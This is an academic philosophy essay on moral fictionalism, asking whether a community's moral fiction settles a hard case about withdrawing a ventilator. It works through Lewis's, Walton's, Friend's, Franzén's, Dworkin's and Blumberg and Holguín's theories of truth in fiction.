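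With this change, Analysis 2 settles the ventilator case only if the community overtly agrees about it. At present some members accept that withdrawal is killing and others deny it, so the background worlds differ and M gives no verdict. Private agreement wouldn't be enough. Suppose all the doctors privately accept that stopping a ventilator isn't killing, but each thinks most of the others disagree. Their agreement isn't overt, so M still gives no verdict. If they then hold a meeting and all say what they think, it becomes true in M that the doctor should move the ventilator, although nobody has changed M's two principles. If they had instead agreed that it is killing, they would also have had to agree on how to rank the two duties for M to give a verdict.

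Analysis 2 has a disadvantage in medical cases. Suppose the community overtly believes that nobody recovers from a certain disease, when in fact half of patients do. On Analysis 2, a patient with this disease has no chance of recovery in M, so the ventilator goes to someone else, whereas on Analysis 1 his real chances count. A test result that only one nurse has read would also not count on Analysis 2, since no overt belief concerns it. Most people would want a moral fiction to use the real prognosis and to rely on agreement only where the facts don't settle the matter. That requires a mixed background, with the actual world for non-moral matters and overt acceptance for moral ones. Neither of Lewis's analyses has this form, though nothing in his approach seems to rule it out.

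### If moral facts are impossible

Analyses 1 and 2 both say that if there are no f-worlds, because no possible world could match the fiction, then "in the fiction f, φ" is vacuously true for every φ. Analysis 0 has the same result, because every claim is true in all the members of an empty set. This affects even the Holmes stories. Watson has a single war wound, but it is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. No possible world contains such a wound, so on the face of it everything is true in the Holmes stories, including that Holmes is a policeman.

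Badura and Berto regard this as the main trouble with Lewis's reliance on possible worlds. They have contradictory stories in mind, but a short argument extends the trouble to morality:

1. If there are no M-worlds, every claim is true in M.
2. In an M-world people know that killing is wrong, and nobody can know what is not so. Killing is therefore wrong there.
3. If moral facts are impossible, there is no possible world where killing is wrong.
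4. So if moral facts are impossible, every claim is true in M.

If the conclusion holds, it is true in M that the doctor may move the ventilator, that she may not, and that killing is a duty. Exactly the same claims would be true in every other moral fiction, including a code that recommends cruelty. A content fictionalist would assert something true by calling lying wrong, and also by calling it a duty. Nobody could track such a fiction, since replacing it with a different one would change none of the verdicts.

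Whether error theorists must accept that moral facts are impossible depends on why they are error theorists. Some think that moral thought is incoherent, and Lillehammer points out that on this view it is necessarily true that there is no moral reality. Suppose the idea of a reason that binds people whatever they want makes no sense, like the idea of a round square. Then there are no such reasons in any possible world. Mackie's claim that the basic constituents of the world include nothing that issues authoritative commands looks more like the claim that there are no ghosts. Ghosts could have existed if the laws of nature had been different, so ghost stories are true in some possible worlds. If error theory is only contingently true, moral facts are possible, so there are M-worlds and premise 3 is not a problem.

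But the contingent version of error theory has odd consequences. If an M-world could match ours in every non-moral respect, two worlds could differ morally without differing in any other way, which many philosophers think is impossible. If M-worlds must differ from ours in some non-moral respect, Analysis 1 makes that difference part of M. Suppose the smallest change to reality that would make anything wrong is the existence of a god whose commands bind everyone. Then it would be true in M that such a god exists, even if M's community consists of atheists who thought they had adopted only two rules, about killing and scarce treatment.

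Lewis handles an inconsistent fiction by extracting several consistent fragments, each made by deleting something, and using Analysis 1 or Analysis 2 to find out what is true in each. He considered two ways of combining the results. The method of intersection counts a claim as true in the whole fiction if it is true in every fragment, while the method of union requires only one. Intersection leaves open whether Watson's wound is in his shoulder or his leg. Union makes it true in the stories that the wound is in his shoulder, and also true that it is in his leg, but not true that he has a wound in both places, because no single fragment contains that.

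This helps with Watson, whose biography is consistent apart from one detail, but it does not answer the argument above about M. If moral facts are impossible, "killing is wrong" is impossible on its own, so the only consistent fragments of M contain no moral principles. García-Carpintero describes a similar difficulty with stories whose contradictions nobody could remove without ruining the plot. The best-known example is Graham Priest's *Sylvan's Box*, whose narrator finds a box that is completely empty and also contains a small wooden figure.

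Badura and Berto deal with such stories by adding impossible worlds, which represent things that could not be the case. In one of these worlds, Priest's box is both empty and occupied, but Priest is not floating in the air in a tutu. Classical logic would let us infer anything from the contradiction, including that he is. But an impossible world need not obey classical logic, so the contradiction can be true in the story without making everything else true.

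Badura and Berto's version of Analysis 2 treats reading as a pretended change of belief. Each reader ranks the worlds, possible and impossible, by how plausible she finds them. When she reads a sentence of the story, she moves every world where it is true above every world where it is not, and leaves the ranking otherwise unchanged. She can return to her old ranking when she closes the book. A claim is true in the fiction if it holds in all the worlds where the story's explicit content is true and which the readers, after these changes, find most plausible given their shared beliefs. The readers are the story's current interpreters, which lets Badura and Berto keep the prejudices of its first audience out of what is true in the story.

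They do not discuss applying this to M, but doing so removes the vacuity. Members who pretend that M is true move the worlds where killing is wrong to the top of their rankings, whether or not such worlds are possible. Among those worlds, they find the ones where killing is not also a duty more plausible, so it is not true in M that killing is a duty.

But impossible worlds also weaken the link between M's principles and its verdicts. In one impossible world, killing is wrong and the spiteful doctor's poisoning is a killing, but the poisoning is not wrong. Logic does not exclude this world, so M contains the verdict that she acts wrongly only because all the members find that world less plausible than one where the conclusion follows. A community that drew different conclusions from the same two principles would have a different fiction.

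The members rank the worlds differently when it comes to the ventilator. Badura and Berto say that when interpreters disagree, the matter is undecided in the story, so the ventilator case would be undecided in M too. But their formal model combines the readers' rankings by arranging the readers in a hierarchy, in which the top reader's preferences prevail and the others only break ties. For a novel, they put the author at the top. If M's community put the senior consultant there, her opinion about withdrawal would become true in M, however many colleagues disagreed. The alternatives are limited, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy certain plausible conditions all at once. The community could settle for an incomplete ranking that includes only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, but that again leaves the ventilator case open.

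### Two absolute duties that clash

M's duties could be absolute, like the rules in Jaquet's utilitarian fiction. If killing is always wrong in M, scarce treatment must always go to the patient most likely to benefit, and the whole community accepts that withdrawing a ventilator is killing, then the doctor must both move the ventilator and leave it where it is. Neither Lewis nor Badura and Berto discuss conflicting duties, but what they say about inconsistent stories is relevant.

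Some philosophers think that a person can be in a real dilemma, where she does wrong whatever she does. If they are right, it is true in M that the doctor has both duties and will break one of them, and this is not a contradiction. But if nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, then no possible world contains both of M's principles and this hospital's shortage.

Analysis 1 holds M's explicit content fixed and adjusts the background, so the closest M-worlds are those where the clash never arises, perhaps because there is a second ventilator in the storeroom. It would then be true in M that the hospital had enough ventilators, which doesn't help a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. To get an answer about her situation, we have to add the shortage to the explicit content, and the expanded fiction is inconsistent in the same way as the stories about Watson's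 wound.

If we keep the facts of the case, we can make the fiction consistent by deleting either principle. Without the duty about scarce treatment, the doctor must leave the ventilator where it is, and without the duty not to kill, she must move it. On the method of intersection, neither verdict is true in the fiction, because each is missing from one of the fragments. But "killing is wrong" is also missing from one fragment, so it is no longer true in the fiction either. We then can't use it to show that the spiteful poisoner acts wrongly, even though the conflict arose only over scarce ventilators. Lewis gave up intersection for stories because it loses some of what the author explicitly wrote.

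How many of a moral code's verdicts survive depends on how we repair it. Lewis allowed us to delete sentences or to correct them by putting something consistent in their place. One correction of M makes killing always wrong and suspends the duty about scarce treatment when fulfilling it would mean killing someone. Another keeps the duty about scarce treatment absolute and makes an exception to the ban on killing when a doctor must withdraw treatment to give it to a likelier survivor. The poisoner acts wrongly on both corrections, so intersection keeps that verdict and leaves only the ventilator case without one.

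Under the method of union, it is true in the fiction that the doctor must move the ventilator and true that she must leave it, but not true that she must do both. Union keeps this conflict from spreading because we may not draw conclusions by combining claims from different fragments. Lewis warned that under union several things can be true together in a fiction although they could not all be true in reality, and that readers may come to believe in a possibility that does not exist. Someone who learned her ethics from this version of M might believe that a conscientious doctor can always fulfil both duties. A doctor who has already made up her mind can also cite M in support of whichever option she prefers, although closing off such excuses was one of Joyce's reasons for keeping moral thought.

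Gregory Currie objected that Lewis had no good reason to prefer union to intersection. García-Carpintero agrees that Lewis's original picture of fiction, on which the author merely pretends to report facts, gives no such reason. The reason has to come from what the author was doing in telling the story. For the Holmes stories, we can appeal to Conan Doyle's likely intentions. M has no author, but revolutionary fictionalists have a purpose for it, which includes settling disputes peacefully. Two opposite verdicts can't settle a dispute, so this purpose favours intersection for verdicts about particular cases. It doesn't favour giving up the principles, which remain useful wherever they don't clash. Lewis thought we could keep both methods as two senses of truth in an inconsistent fiction, and a community could likewise use union for its principles and intersection for its verdicts.

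García-Carpintero also uses the two methods to separate kinds of open question in ordinary fiction. Viewers of *Blade Runner* disagree about whether its hero, Deckard, is an artificial human, and he thinks a film can support two interpretations equally well. Union suits a case like this, because we may imagine either answer. Intersection suits idle questions, such as Lestrade's blood type, where we should not imagine any particular answer. The dispute over the ventilator resembles the one about Deckard, since each side can defend its reading from M's own principles. If we treat it that way, M supports both verdicts, and the doctor faces a conflict in a case where Analyses 1 and 2 gave no verdict.

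## Do other theories of fictional truth settle more cases?

Lewis's analyses leave the ventilator case open because some M-worlds where the doctor should move the machine are as close to the background as any where she should leave it. Other philosophers work out what is true in a story by asking what an audience is supposed to imagine, how readers fill out a text with facts and commitments of their own, or which reading makes the story best. One of these approaches might yield a verdict in M where Lewis's analyses yield none.

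### Walton's games of make-believe

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton compared novels to props in a children's game, such as tree stumps that count as bears. In the game, a stump counts as a bear even if nobody has noticed it. On his account, a claim is true in a fiction if the game's participants are supposed to imagine it, whether or not any of them does.

M's second principle works like the rule about stumps because it makes each patient's real chance of recovery a prop. The free ventilator should therefore go to the patient who in fact has the better chance, even if every doctor has misread the scans. The occupied ventilator is more like a fallen log. The children can all see the log and agree about its length, but they never decided whether logs count as stumps.

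Like Lewis, Walton needed rules for getting from a story's primary truths, which are evident in the work itself, to the truths they imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two that he discussed. If the primary truths are p1 to pn, then:

- Reality Principle: q is true in the fiction if and only if, had p1 to pn been the case, q would have been the case.
- Mutual Belief Principle: q is true in the fiction if and only if people in the society where it originated mutually and openly believed that, had p1 to pn been the case, q would have been the case.

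These principles resemble Lewis's Analyses 1 and 2, but they don't mention possible worlds or a narrator. Walton's best example for the second is a society where everyone believes the earth is flat. Someone there tells a story about sailors who venture far out to sea, without mentioning the earth's shape. By the Reality Principle, the sailors are on a round earth and in no danger of falling off, but the teller and his audience understand that there is a precipice somewhere ahead of the sailors.

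Walton's Mutual Belief Principle has an advantage over Analysis 2 for error theorists. Their belief worlds contain no moral facts, so a fictionalist who used Analysis 2 had to replace their beliefs with what they accept in make-believe. The Mutual Belief Principle requires only a belief in a conditional. An error theorist can sincerely believe that if killing were wrong, it would be wrong to poison a patient out of spite, so M's easy verdicts follow without any change to the background beliefs. But the community shares no such belief about the occupied ventilator. Some members think that if M's principles were true, the doctor should move it, and others think she should not, so M still contains no verdict on that case.

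Walton admitted that both principles go wrong. The Mutual Belief Principle can make a society's prejudices true in its stories, as Analysis 2 can. Neither principle explains why zombies in a traditional zombie film can't run, since nobody has beliefs about how real zombies would move. In Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, Mrs Verloc has killed her husband and is fleeing to the Continent when a newspaper reports that a lady passenger has committed suicide from a cross-Channel boat. Readers rightly conclude that it was her, though in real life the same headline might easily have been about someone else. Walton concluded that his principles were rules of thumb, and that no single principle governs how readers and critics establish what is true in a story.

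If he is right, a verdict could be true in M even if nobody could derive it from a rule. An experienced doctor might simply see it, as an experienced reader sees that the dead woman is Mrs Verloc. But experienced doctors see opposite verdicts in the ventilator case, and without a rule it is hard to show that either side has misread M. Walton also allowed critics to dismiss some questions as silly, such as how Othello can speak superb verse while distressed, but a doctor with two patients and one ventilator can't dismiss the question of who gets it.

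### Reality as the default

In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend agrees with Walton that no single rule of inference covers every story, but she thinks that all such rules start from what she calls the Reality Assumption. This is the assumption that everything really true is also true in a fiction, unless the work excludes it. It supplies the facts that readers use when they make inferences, but it is not itself a way of inferring new truths from a text.

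Friend's view and the Reality Principle differ over strange stories. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the earth is a supercomputer that intelligent mice created. If that were so, much else might be different, including how human minds work, and the Reality Principle would give us little reason to explain the hero's reactions by ordinary psychology. Yet readers do so without hesitation, and on Friend's view they are right to, because they give up a fact about the real world only where the story conflicts with it.

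Friend supports this with experiments. In one, Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein gave people three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and asked whether facts the stories never mentioned were true in them. Participants carried over about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts into the realistic story. For the other two stories, the mathematical rate stayed the same and the scientific rate fell to around half. Even in the least realistic story, they kept over a quarter of the social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose. These results show how people read, and Friend adds that people should keep reading this way because authors write for readers who will fill in a story like this.

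The Reality Assumption keeps out the commanding god that Analysis 1 might have added to M. On Friend's approach, the community accepts M's two principles and keeps every fact they do not exclude, including the absence of gods, so it never has to ask what else would be different if killing were wrong. Friend also lets readers turn to a society's beliefs where they cannot otherwise understand part of a story. This comes close to the mixed background M needs, in which the patients' prognoses come from the real world and moral matters depend on what the community jointly accepts.

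Critics object that the Reality Assumption fills stories with irrelevant truths. For example, it would be true in Voltaire's *Candide* (1759) that the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. Friend replies that readers need not think about this. It is true in the story only in the sense that readers should imagine it rather than its denial if the question came up and they had to choose. Otherwise *Candide* would be a kind of science fiction with its own physics. For M, these extra truths are welcome, because a blood clot that no scan has picked up affects a patient's chances, and a doctor would want it to count.

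Moral truths are harder for error theorists to carry over. Friend gives the example that readers know, without being told, that Huckleberry Finn does the right thing when he helps Jim escape from slavery, although Huck thinks he is sinning. A moral realist can say that this is true in the novel because helping someone escape from slavery really is right. An error theorist thinks that nothing is really right, and the Reality Assumption would make that true in the novel too, unless something in the novel excluded it. An error theorist who wants to agree with other readers about Huck has to restrict the assumption to non-moral facts and find another source for the novel's moral truths.

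The case of the occupied ventilator therefore remains unsettled. Friend never claimed that her theory settles every question about a fiction. As far as she knows, Swift doesn't give the colour of Gulliver's eyes, and there was no real Gulliver to check. In the ventilator case, we can draw on real facts about the machine, the diagnoses and the likely course of both illnesses, but on error theory there is no real moral verdict to draw on.

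Franzén (2021), in *Fictional Truth*, defends the Reality Principle. He keeps Walton's conditional but expands its first half, the story's primary truths, to include everything the author communicates to readers, whether or not she states it. Readers know that Conrad would not mention an unrelated suicide at that point, so Mrs Verloc's death is a primary truth, and so is the precipice in the tale about the sailors. Franzén's best example of an implied truth comes from *Crime and Punishment*. When Dostoevsky wrote the novel, nobody had discovered that a bacterium causes consumption. But Katerina Ivanovna has the same disease that real people have, so it is true in the novel that a bacterium caused it and that modern medicine could have treated her.

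One might suspect Franzén of saving the principle by moving every awkward case into the primary truths. He answers that people always communicate more than they literally state, in fiction and elsewhere, and that nobody has given a reason to exclude the unstated part. That seems fair, and it can make a difference to M. Suppose the community adopted M after a scandal in which a doctor had disconnected a patient to free a bed. Everyone present would have understood "killing is wrong" to cover this, so it would be a primary truth of M that withdrawal without the patient's consent is killing. Only the ranking of the two duties would remain open.

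The community in our example has no such history. Its members are more like readers of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, who can trust the governess who narrates the events, in which case the house is haunted, or take her to be deluded, in which case it isn't. Franzén says that each reading settles the primary truths differently. He is inclined to think that neither is the right one, so it is indeterminate whether there are ghosts in the story. Likewise, members can read "killing" so that it excludes withdrawal, in which case the doctor should move the ventilator, or so that it includes withdrawal, in which case the ranking of the duties stays open. If neither reading is the right one, it would be indeterminate whether M contains a verdict.

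Some verdicts might hold only until someone questions them. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022), in *Elusive Fictional Truth*, point out that some young people have false teeth, so facts about the real world do not show that Harry Potter's teeth are his own. They think this is still true in the novels, because readers may properly ignore the possibility that his teeth are false. If someone raises that possibility, and nothing in the novels rules it out, it stops being true by default that his teeth are real. They model this on Lewis's theory of knowledge, on which a parent who has watched her child walk into school knows that the child is there until a sceptic suggests she might have dropped off a goblin in disguise.

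Applied to M, this makes hard cases more common. Before anyone wondered whether stopping a machine could be killing, it may have been true by default that the doctor could move the ventilator. The first person to ask the question would have removed that default. Verdicts that follow from M's explicit principles are safer, since the poisoner can't escape them by raising doubts. But a doctor who disliked a default could remove it by mentioning a possibility her colleagues had ignored.

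### Readers who refuse

After Friend's treatment of Huckleberry Finn, error theorists still need a source of moral content other than moral facts. Readers are an obvious candidate, because they don't always accept an author's moral claims. In Brian Weatherson's short story "Death on a Freeway" (2004), Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane and holding up traffic. Craig, another driver, shoots them both. The narrator adds that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued where they weren't in anyone's way. Readers accept these events, but most will not accept that Craig did the right thing, even in the story.

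Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, David Hume described it in 1757. He thought that readers could easily enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but not poems that describe vicious conduct without condemning it. Walton's example is a sentence saying that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Tamar Szabó Gendler observed that readers of such a sentence start to hear the narrator as someone with an opinion and want to reply, "That's what you think."

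This suggests an argument about where moral content comes from:

1. Authors can normally make something true in a story by writing it.
2. Weatherson cannot make it true in his story that Craig did the right thing.
3. So what is morally true in a story depends partly on something other than the author's word, and the likeliest source is the commitments that readers share.

Kathleen Stock rejects the second premise. On her theory, a story's content is exactly what its author intends readers to imagine, so if Weatherson meant them to imagine that Craig did the right thing, then in the story he did, and readers are merely failing to imagine it. Nanay, in *Imaginative Resistance and Conversational Implicature*, also thinks the cases are puzzling for theories of fictional truth only if we make certain assumptions about what fictional truth is. Ordinary readers seem to make those assumptions. In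 a 2014 study, Shen-yi Liao and colleagues found that whether people could imagine such a claim went together with whether they thought it was true in the story. Stock's reply also helps little with M, which has no author. If members can't make-believe that a cruel act is right, it is hard to see how their game could include that claim.

The step to the conclusion is weaker, because the verdicts could have another source. Weatherson and Walton think that more basic facts make moral claims true. Once an author has described those facts, a moral claim holds in the story only if some of them make it true, and nothing about a traffic jam could make it right to shoot two people. A realist will say that this connection between facts and verdicts holds in reality and in every story. Readers would then be importing moral truths, and their shared commitments would matter only because those commitments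 are correct.

An error theorist denies any such connection in reality but can still explain why people resist. Stephen Yablo holds that whether some concepts apply in a story depends on how readers respond to what the author describes. These concepts aren't only moral. Readers also balk if an author describes a five-fingered maple leaf and then calls it oval. So resistance is no special sign of moral facts. A committed fictionalist might balk at Craig's story because she brings her moral make-believe to the book, much as people who know one dragon tale expect the dragon in the next to breathe fire. This also lets her say that Huck does the right thing. The cases don't count against her account, but they don't prove it either, since the realist can explain them too.

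Resistance also limits which fictions revolutionary fictionalists can choose. Suppose an economist proved that a rule denying treatment to everyone over eighty would be more useful than M. The members could vote for the rule and then find that they reacted to "it was right to turn her away" as readers react to Craig's story, taking it as the economist's opinion. The rule would then be much less useful, because people could not pretend to believe it.

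We can test the ventilator case in the same way with a story in which a doctor disconnects the first patient, who dies, and saves the second, and the narrator adds that she did the right thing. The members who think that withdrawal is not killing will accept this, but many of the others will resist it, so their shared commitments don't settle the case. A reader with no view about ventilators would probably let the author decide, though she would never let an author decide about Craig. Authors can therefore settle hard cases by stipulation, but they do so by adding the verdict to the story.

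### Dworkin's chain novel

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a hard case nearly always has a right answer, even when no statute or precedent covers it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he compared judges to a group of novelists who write one book in turn. Each novelist reads the chapters so far, decides what kind of story they tell, and adds the next one. The novelist's interpretation must fit most of what the others have written, and among the interpretations that fit, the novelist should choose the one that makes the book the best novel it can be. In Dworkin's example, *A Christmas Carol*, a novelist who takes over early might treat Scrooge as irredeemably wicked or as a good man whom a greedy society has spoiled. Near the end, once Scrooge has begun to reform, the first interpretation hardly fits.

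One of his favourite legal examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The principle was not in the statute, but it fitted much of existing law and made better sense of it.

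Dworkin also applied the idea to truth in fiction. In an essay reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he imagined scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he had been a real person. If they may assert only what Dickens wrote and what follows from it, they must leave many questions unanswered. If they may also assert any claim that explains David's known behaviour better than its denial does, they can argue about matters that Dickens never mentioned, such as whether David had a sexual relationship with his schoolfriend Steerforth.

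The test of fit helps narrow the interpretations of the ventilator case. Suppose that doctors in the community already disconnect patients who ask them to, and nobody calls this killing. Then the claim that withdrawal is always killing fits badly. Suppose also that a visitor once unplugged a patient he hated, and everybody called that killing. Then the claim that withdrawal is never killing fits badly too. But both cases fit the interpretation that withdrawal is killing unless the patient agrees, and also the interpretation that it is killing unless a doctor does it as part of her medical work. The first patient has not agreed, so these two interpretations give different verdicts on whether this doctor would be killing him.

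Stanley Fish objected that the earlier chapters constrain no one, because each novelist finds in them what his own way of reading puts there. The objection goes too far in M's case, because members describe the visitor's act in the same way whatever theory they hold, and that shared description rules out some interpretations.

The second test then decides between interpretations, so it needs a standard for which is better. Dworkin believed in moral truth, and he held that the better interpretation of the law was the one that showed it in a morally better light. Mackie objected in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977) that this made the law partly subjective, because judgements about what is morally best are subjective. An error theorist needs a different standard.

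M's own principles don't settle the case, because what they require here depends on whether withdrawal is killing. If each member uses her own convictions, members will reach different answers, and none of them will have misread the shared fiction. Simplicity is a non-moral standard, but the two interpretations are about equally simple, and few people would want a patient's life to depend on which was simpler.

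Usefulness is the most natural standard for a fictionalist, and the chain novel offers a way for it to determine what is true in the fiction. If the community adopts Dworkin's method along with M's two principles, then the more useful of the interpretations that fit is true in M, even if nobody has worked out which one it is. Earlier, usefulness seemed only to give a community a reason to adopt a rule. The economist's rule about people over eighty would still be excluded, because it fits nothing the members have accepted.

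On these terms M probably contains a verdict on the ventilator, and that verdict depends on evidence about how many lives each interpretation would save and how much each would frighten patients. The community would still have to decide how much fit to sacrifice for a more useful rule, and very rare cases could still end in ties. The method settles more than Lewis's analyses because the community has accepted a further rule, and members who don't want usefulness to decide such matters have no reason to accept that rule.

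### A single world for every story

Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that there is an answer to whether Holmes had an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first met Watson. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, argue that there is an answer, although nobody can know it. On their theory, a single possible world determines what is true in a story, and a possible world settles every precise question.

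Their evidence comes from people's attitudes towards open questions in fiction. The television series *JAG* ends with its two main characters, Mac and Harm, engaged but posted to different countries. They agree to toss a coin to decide which of them will resign and join the other. Their friend Bud tosses it, and the series ends with the coin in the air. Blumberg and Holguín assume that the writers never had any view about how it landed. They then ask which attitudes a viewer who knows all this can reasonably have to the claim that it landed heads, and compare them with attitudes to the claim that a borderline bald man is bald.

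| Attitude | The coin landed heads | The borderline man is bald |
|---|---|---|
| Know | No | No |
| Be sure | No | No |
| Think or doubt | Yes, if the coin is biased | No |
| Give it a probability | Yes | No |
| Wonder | Yes | No |
| Hope | Yes | No |
| Wish it were so | No | No |

A viewer can't wish that the coin had landed heads, because people wish for what they are sure is not the case, and she isn't sure of that.

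This is awkward for the usual view, on which a claim is true in a story only if it holds in every world that fits what the story settles. A viewer who knows that *JAG* leaves the toss open would know that it is not true in the story that the coin landed heads, and so would know whether it landed heads. She should then give heads a probability of zero, have nothing left to wonder about, and be free to wish that it had landed heads. All of this seems wrong. Saying that open claims are neither true nor false doesn't help. "The king of France is happy" is a standard example of a claim that may lack a truth value, and people who know that France has no king don't wonder whether he is happy.

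The argument for a single world starts from an ordinary inference. If a viewer doesn't know that the coin landed heads, and doesn't know that it didn't, then she doesn't know whether it landed heads. Blumberg and Holguín argue that this inference is valid only if "it is not true in *JAG* that the coin landed heads" is equivalent to "it is true in *JAG* that the coin did not land heads", and likewise for every other claim. If two worlds represented the story, with heads in one and tails in the other, neither "the coin landed heads" nor its negation would hold in both, so neither would be true in the story. The equivalence would then fail, so only one world can represent the story.

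They suggest that the story's world is the one that would be real if everything the story settles were true. Many worlds fit that description equally well, and they accept that the selection among them is arbitrary. The answers are therefore unknowable, because no evidence about the text or its author bears on an arbitrary selection. They compare this to asking how a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed. People may think there is an answer, but they can't find out what it is.

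If the theory also holds for M, then either it is true in M that the doctor may move the ventilator or it is true in M that she may not. Blumberg and Holguín allow an exception for a story that explicitly contains a gap, such as one about a red cube that is neither scarlet nor not scarlet. The community has failed to settle the matter, but it hasn't put an explicit gap like that into M.

But nobody could track the verdict. Someone who tracked it would give the verdict because it is true in M, and would have answered differently if M had contained the opposite. A doctor who says "move it" might be right, but only by luck, since she would have said the same if the arbitrary selection had gone the other way. A system that had studied every case the community ever decided would be in the same position. Probabilities sometimes help with stories. It is reasonable to think that Elizabeth Bennet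 is more likely to die in her seventies than to live to 110, because there are facts about how long people live. There are no comparable facts about how often one duty outweighs another. The community also wanted verdicts to settle disputes, and a verdict that nobody can discover would not settle any.

The theory may not apply to the whole ventilator case, because a world settles only precise questions. People can sensibly answer "yes and no" when asked whether a borderline man is bald, but nobody would say that when asked whether Holmes has an even number of hairs. Many people would say that withdrawing a ventilator is killing in one sense and not in another. So whether it is killing seems to be an imprecise question, like whether the man is bald, and only the ranking of the two duties seems to be a precise one.

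A defender of Lewis could also accept the judgements about the coin without accepting a single world. When viewers wonder how the coin landed, they may be pretending to have watched real events. Someone who left the room while a real coin was in the air wouldn't know how it landed. She could give heads a probability of one half and hope for it, but she couldn't wish that it had landed heads, because for all she knew it had. This matches the *JAG* column of the table, and the defender can still say, outside the pretence, that the story contains no answer. Blumberg and Holguín consider the objection that there is no fact of the matter about the toss, and they reply that they trust the ordinary judgements more than the theory behind the objection. The explanation from pretence keeps those judgements. As part of their moral make-believe, members of M's community could likewise wonder whether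 the doctor may move the ventilator, even if M contains no verdict.

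## What follows when the moral fiction is silent on a case?

On most theories of fictional truth, M contains no verdict on the occupied ventilator. Gaps like this don't trouble readers of Conan Doyle, because no practical decision depends on the colour of Moriarty's eyes. But the members of M's community use "wrong" and "permissible" to decide what to do and whom to blame, so they need to know what to call an act that M doesn't cover.

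### Silence, indeterminacy and vagueness

Philosophers of fiction don't agree on what to call such gaps. Blumberg and Holguín say it is fictionally indeterminate whether Holmes has an odd number of hairs. Williams and Woodward, in *The Cognitive Role of Fictionality*, say that a story is incomplete on such a matter, and they keep the word "indeterminate" for other problems. If we add vague words to the problems they separate, M's community could face four different situations:

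- M is silent. All the members agree that disconnecting the first patient would be killing, but they have never ranked the two duties. It is not true in M that the doctor may move the ventilator, and it is not true in M that she may not.
- It is indeterminate what M contains. On Lewis's Analysis 2, with make-believe as the background, a moral claim is true in M if nearly everyone overtly accepts it. Suppose that a rule allowing doctors to disconnect patients who ask for it slowly gains support. When half the members accept the rule, it is not part of M, and when all of them do, it is. At 85 per cent, it may be unsettled whether "nearly everyone" accepts it, and so whether it is part of M.
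- It is true in M that the matter is indeterminate. After a long meeting, the members adopt a clause saying that when two patients have almost equal chances, there is no fact about which of them should get the ventilator. Anyone who then insists that one of them has the better claim gets M wrong.
- A vague word in one of M's principles has a borderline case. Suppose the members add a duty not to neglect small children. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, borrows an example from Miriam Schoenfield in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds.

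Not knowing M's verdict is different from M being silent. A doctor who hasn't seen the scans doesn't know which of two patients should have the free ventilator, but according to M, one of them should. Gamester remarks that he is uncertain how much cash is in his wallet but doesn't think the amount is vague. He suggests that to regard a moral matter as indeterminate, we must also think that no inquiry could resolve it.

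Whether Darryl's case is one of ignorance depends on what vagueness is. Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can know because a tiny change in how people use the word would have moved them. On this view, M contains a verdict on 30 seconds, but the members can't find it. Other philosophers think that our use of a vague word doesn't determine which of its possible boundaries it has. It would then be indeterminate which precise rule the members adopted, and therefore indeterminate what M contains. Still others think that the world itself can be fuzzy. If every M-world is fuzzy about Darryl, it is true in M that his case is indeterminate.

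This sort of vagueness is less of a problem than the ventilator case. Darryl can stay well clear of the borderline by looking up after three seconds, but the doctor has only two options, and the members disagree about both.

### Rosen's worry about possible worlds

The best-studied problem about silence comes from a different kind of fictionalism. Philosophers often explain claims about what could have happened by talking about possible worlds. They may say, for instance, that there could have been blue swans because there is a possible world where swans are blue. Lewis believed that these worlds exist and are as real as ours. In 1990, Gideon Rosen described a fictionalist who treats Lewis's theory as a useful story. She thinks that there really could have been blue swans, but she doesn't believe in the other worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Fictionalism* (2002) gives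 the equivalence at the centre of her view:

Possibly P if and only if, according to the fiction of possible worlds, P is true at some possible world.

Lewis's theory does not settle how many separate physical objects a single world can contain. Let κ be some very large infinite number on which the theory is silent. Skiba and Woodward, in *Fictionalist Strategies in Metaphysics*, show how this leads the fictionalist into a contradiction:

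1. It is not true in the fiction that some world contains κ objects.
2. It is not true in the fiction that no world contains κ objects.
3. There could have been κ objects if and only if, in the fiction, some world contains κ objects.
4. It is not the case that there could have been κ objects if and only if, in the fiction, no world contains κ objects.

1 and 3 imply that there could not have been κ objects, while 2 and 4 imply that there could have been.

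Lewis could say that he didn't know whether there could have been κ objects, because he thought the worlds existed regardless of what his theory left out. Daniel Nolan points out in *Rosen's Incompleteness Worry* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that a fictionalist can't say this as easily. If the story determines what is possible, someone who knows that the story is silent already knows that it is not true that there could have been κ objects.

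### Neither wrong nor permissible

Now suppose that a community wants its everyday moral claims to be true, and ties them to M in the same way:

- An act is wrong if and only if it is true in M that it is wrong.
- An act is permissible if and only if it is true in M that it is permissible.

These equivalences work well for settled cases. The poisoner acts wrongly, because it is true in M that she does. But in the ventilator case, a doctor who asks whether it would be wrong to move the machine finds no such verdict in M, so she concludes that it wouldn't be wrong. Her colleague asks whether it would be permissible to move it, doesn't find that verdict either, and concludes that it wouldn't be. She is ready to move the ventilator and he is ready to stop her, although both have read M correctly.

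An error theorist might accept both conclusions, since on her view an act can literally be neither wrong nor permissible. But M's members talk about permission in the ordinary way, so it is true in M that an act is permissible if and only if it is not wrong. If truth in M is enough to make a moral claim true in everyday talk, this is true in everyday talk too. The doctor's conclusion that moving the ventilator is not wrong then implies that it is permissible, which contradicts her colleague's conclusion that it isn't.

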